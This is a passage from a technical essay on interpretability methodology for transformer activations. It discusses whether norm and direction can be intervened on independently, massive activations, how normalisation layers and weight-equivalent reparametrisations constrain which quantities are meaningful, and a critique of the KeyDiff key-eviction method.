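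Direction is harder to intervene on than norm because it isn't a single number. "Turn by 14 degrees and keep the norm" describes a vast number of possible edits, whereas "halve the norm and keep the direction" describes only one. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with obesity, since different ways of losing the same weight may have different effects on mortality. Some conclude that the effect of obesity isn't well defined. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (Pearl, 2018) uses structural causal models, which represent each variable as a function of its causes, to interpret causal claims about such quantities.

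The difficulty is serious for activations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that predictions can be far more sensitive to rotation towards some directions than towards others, so a 14-degree turn has no single effect. A researcher can avoid the ambiguity by naming the target of the rotation or by reporting an average over a stated set of random rotations. That average again depends on the inner product, because directions that are evenly spread under one inner product are unevenly spread under another. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* expresses doubt that a general recipe for choosing cause variables could settle such questions.

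### Do norm and direction vary independently in real states?

A mathematically possible combination of norm and direction may never occur in the network. At the first token of LLaMA2-13B, the two massive activations have standard deviations of about 1 per cent of their averages. They account for nearly all of the state's norm and determine most of its direction. A state with that direction and half the norm is therefore off-distribution, and so is an ordinary token's state scaled up to a norm of 1,500.

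One mechanism in the MLPs links norm and direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations to a single coordinate in the input to one MLP. When that coordinate is large enough (or small enough, depending on the model), the MLP's output approaches a mixture of a few columns of its last weight matrix, and those columns have very large entries in the same few places. Since the MLP of a pre-norm transformer reads a normalised input, the direction of the state before the MLP largely determines whether the state after it has an extremely large norm.

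At ordinary tokens the norm and direction may be more independent, but the range of norms can be narrow, as it is at the last prompt token in Llama and Qwen models. Some of that variation could be predictable from the direction. A researcher could test this by training a regression to predict the norm from the direction and treating the prediction error as the norm's independent range. If the norm had a standard deviation of 10 per cent and the regression explained 90 per cent of the variance, the remaining standard deviation would be about 3 per cent. Lengthening a state by 20 per cent would then put its norm more than six standard deviations above the value predicted from its direction.

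Such an experiment shows how the network would respond to a state with a larger norm, which can be enough to establish a mechanism. It is weaker evidence about what the norm does on ordinary text, where the norm may hardly vary independently of direction. The four-way swap of norms and directions has the same limit. Its two unmixed states occur naturally, but the two mixed ones may not, so an apparent interaction between norm and direction could be the network's response to the mismatch.

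The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a comparable inference about earthquakes. Nobody can move continental plates, so the philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price appeal to models that seismologists can manipulate. The encyclopedia objects that a small model may leave out processes that matter at full scale, so the inference requires the same causal processes to operate in both. For activations, the corresponding danger is pernicious divergence, in which an unnatural state activates hidden pathways. A partial check is to increase the change gradually from 1 or 2 per cent, which is within the independent range. A sudden jump in the effect would suggest that a new process had taken over, but a smooth curve wouldn't rule this out.

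### How much do the normalisation layers settle?

A defender of the usual split can reply that the network has an origin and a scale, because every RMSNorm layer divides by the activation's Euclidean length measured from zero. On this view, that length is the relevant norm.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) offers a way to test this reply. Two sets of weights can compute exactly the same function but produce different internal activations. A quantity that differs between them is a property of the weights, not of the function. The table applies this test to the residual stream of an RMSNorm transformer, after folding each $\gamma$ into the weights that follow it.

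| Change made to every state in the stream | Norms | Angles | Can changes to the weights keep the function the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the same rotation | Unchanged | Unchanged | Yes |
| Multiply by the same positive number | All scaled equally | Unchanged | Yes, if $\varepsilon = 0$ |
| Add the same vector | Changed | Changed | No |
| Stretch one coordinate | Changed | Changed | No |

The last two changes alter the divisor by a different factor for each state, and no fixed weights can undo that. Angles measured from zero and ratios between norms are therefore properties of the function, but the absolute norm is not, which is a good reason to express perturbation sizes as fractions of the norm. Park and colleagues' argument for a free choice of inner product doesn't apply here, because it concerns the state after the last normalisation layer, where only a fixed matrix remains.

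In GPT-2, Pythia and other models with LayerNorm, the relevant norm is that of the activation after subtracting the average of its coordinates, because LayerNorm removes that average. For example, adding 10 to every coordinate of (1, −1, 2, −2) raises its norm from 3.2 to 20.2, but the next component's input stays the same.

The reply fails inside attention, where many models do not normalise queries and keys before taking their dot product. Doubling every query and halving every key leaves the attention scores unchanged, so the norm of a key has no meaning on its own. Other changes to the weights also preserve the scores but alter the angles between keys. Yao and colleagues use this to criticise the explanation for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Two equivalent sets of weights could lead KeyDiff to discard different tokens.

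Even in the residual stream, the reply doesn't determine how large a change of direction is, because each normalisation layer multiplies the state by its own gains $\gamma$ after dividing by the norm. For example, a layer whose gains are all 1 maps the earlier vectors (100, 3, 4) and (100, 4, 3) to vectors 0.8 degrees apart. A layer with a gain of 0.01 on the first coordinate and 1 on the others maps them to vectors proportional to (1, 3, 4) and (1, 4, 3), which are 16 degrees apart. The second angle is about twenty times as large, although both layers divide by the same norm.

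Nor can a researcher simply use the angle after the gains. Doubling one gain and halving the weights that read that coordinate leaves the component's computation the same but changes this angle. Only the combination of gains and weights matters. For keys, Yao and colleagues propose a distance that respects this:

$$d(k_1, k_2)^2 = \mathbb{E}_q\big[(q \cdot (k_1 - k_2))^2\big],$$

the average squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other, over the queries $q$ that actually occur. Equivalent sets of weights give the same distance. A similar measure for the residual stream would record how much a rotation changes the inputs to a component's neurons and attention scores. It would give a different answer for each component, so two rotations of 14 degrees could be equal in the stream and very unequal for the next MLP.

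Yao and colleagues accept the objection that researchers usually study one trained network, and that the network's coordinates and gains are facts about it. But they say that anyone who wants to generalise from these facts must show that they hold across random seeds and training runs.
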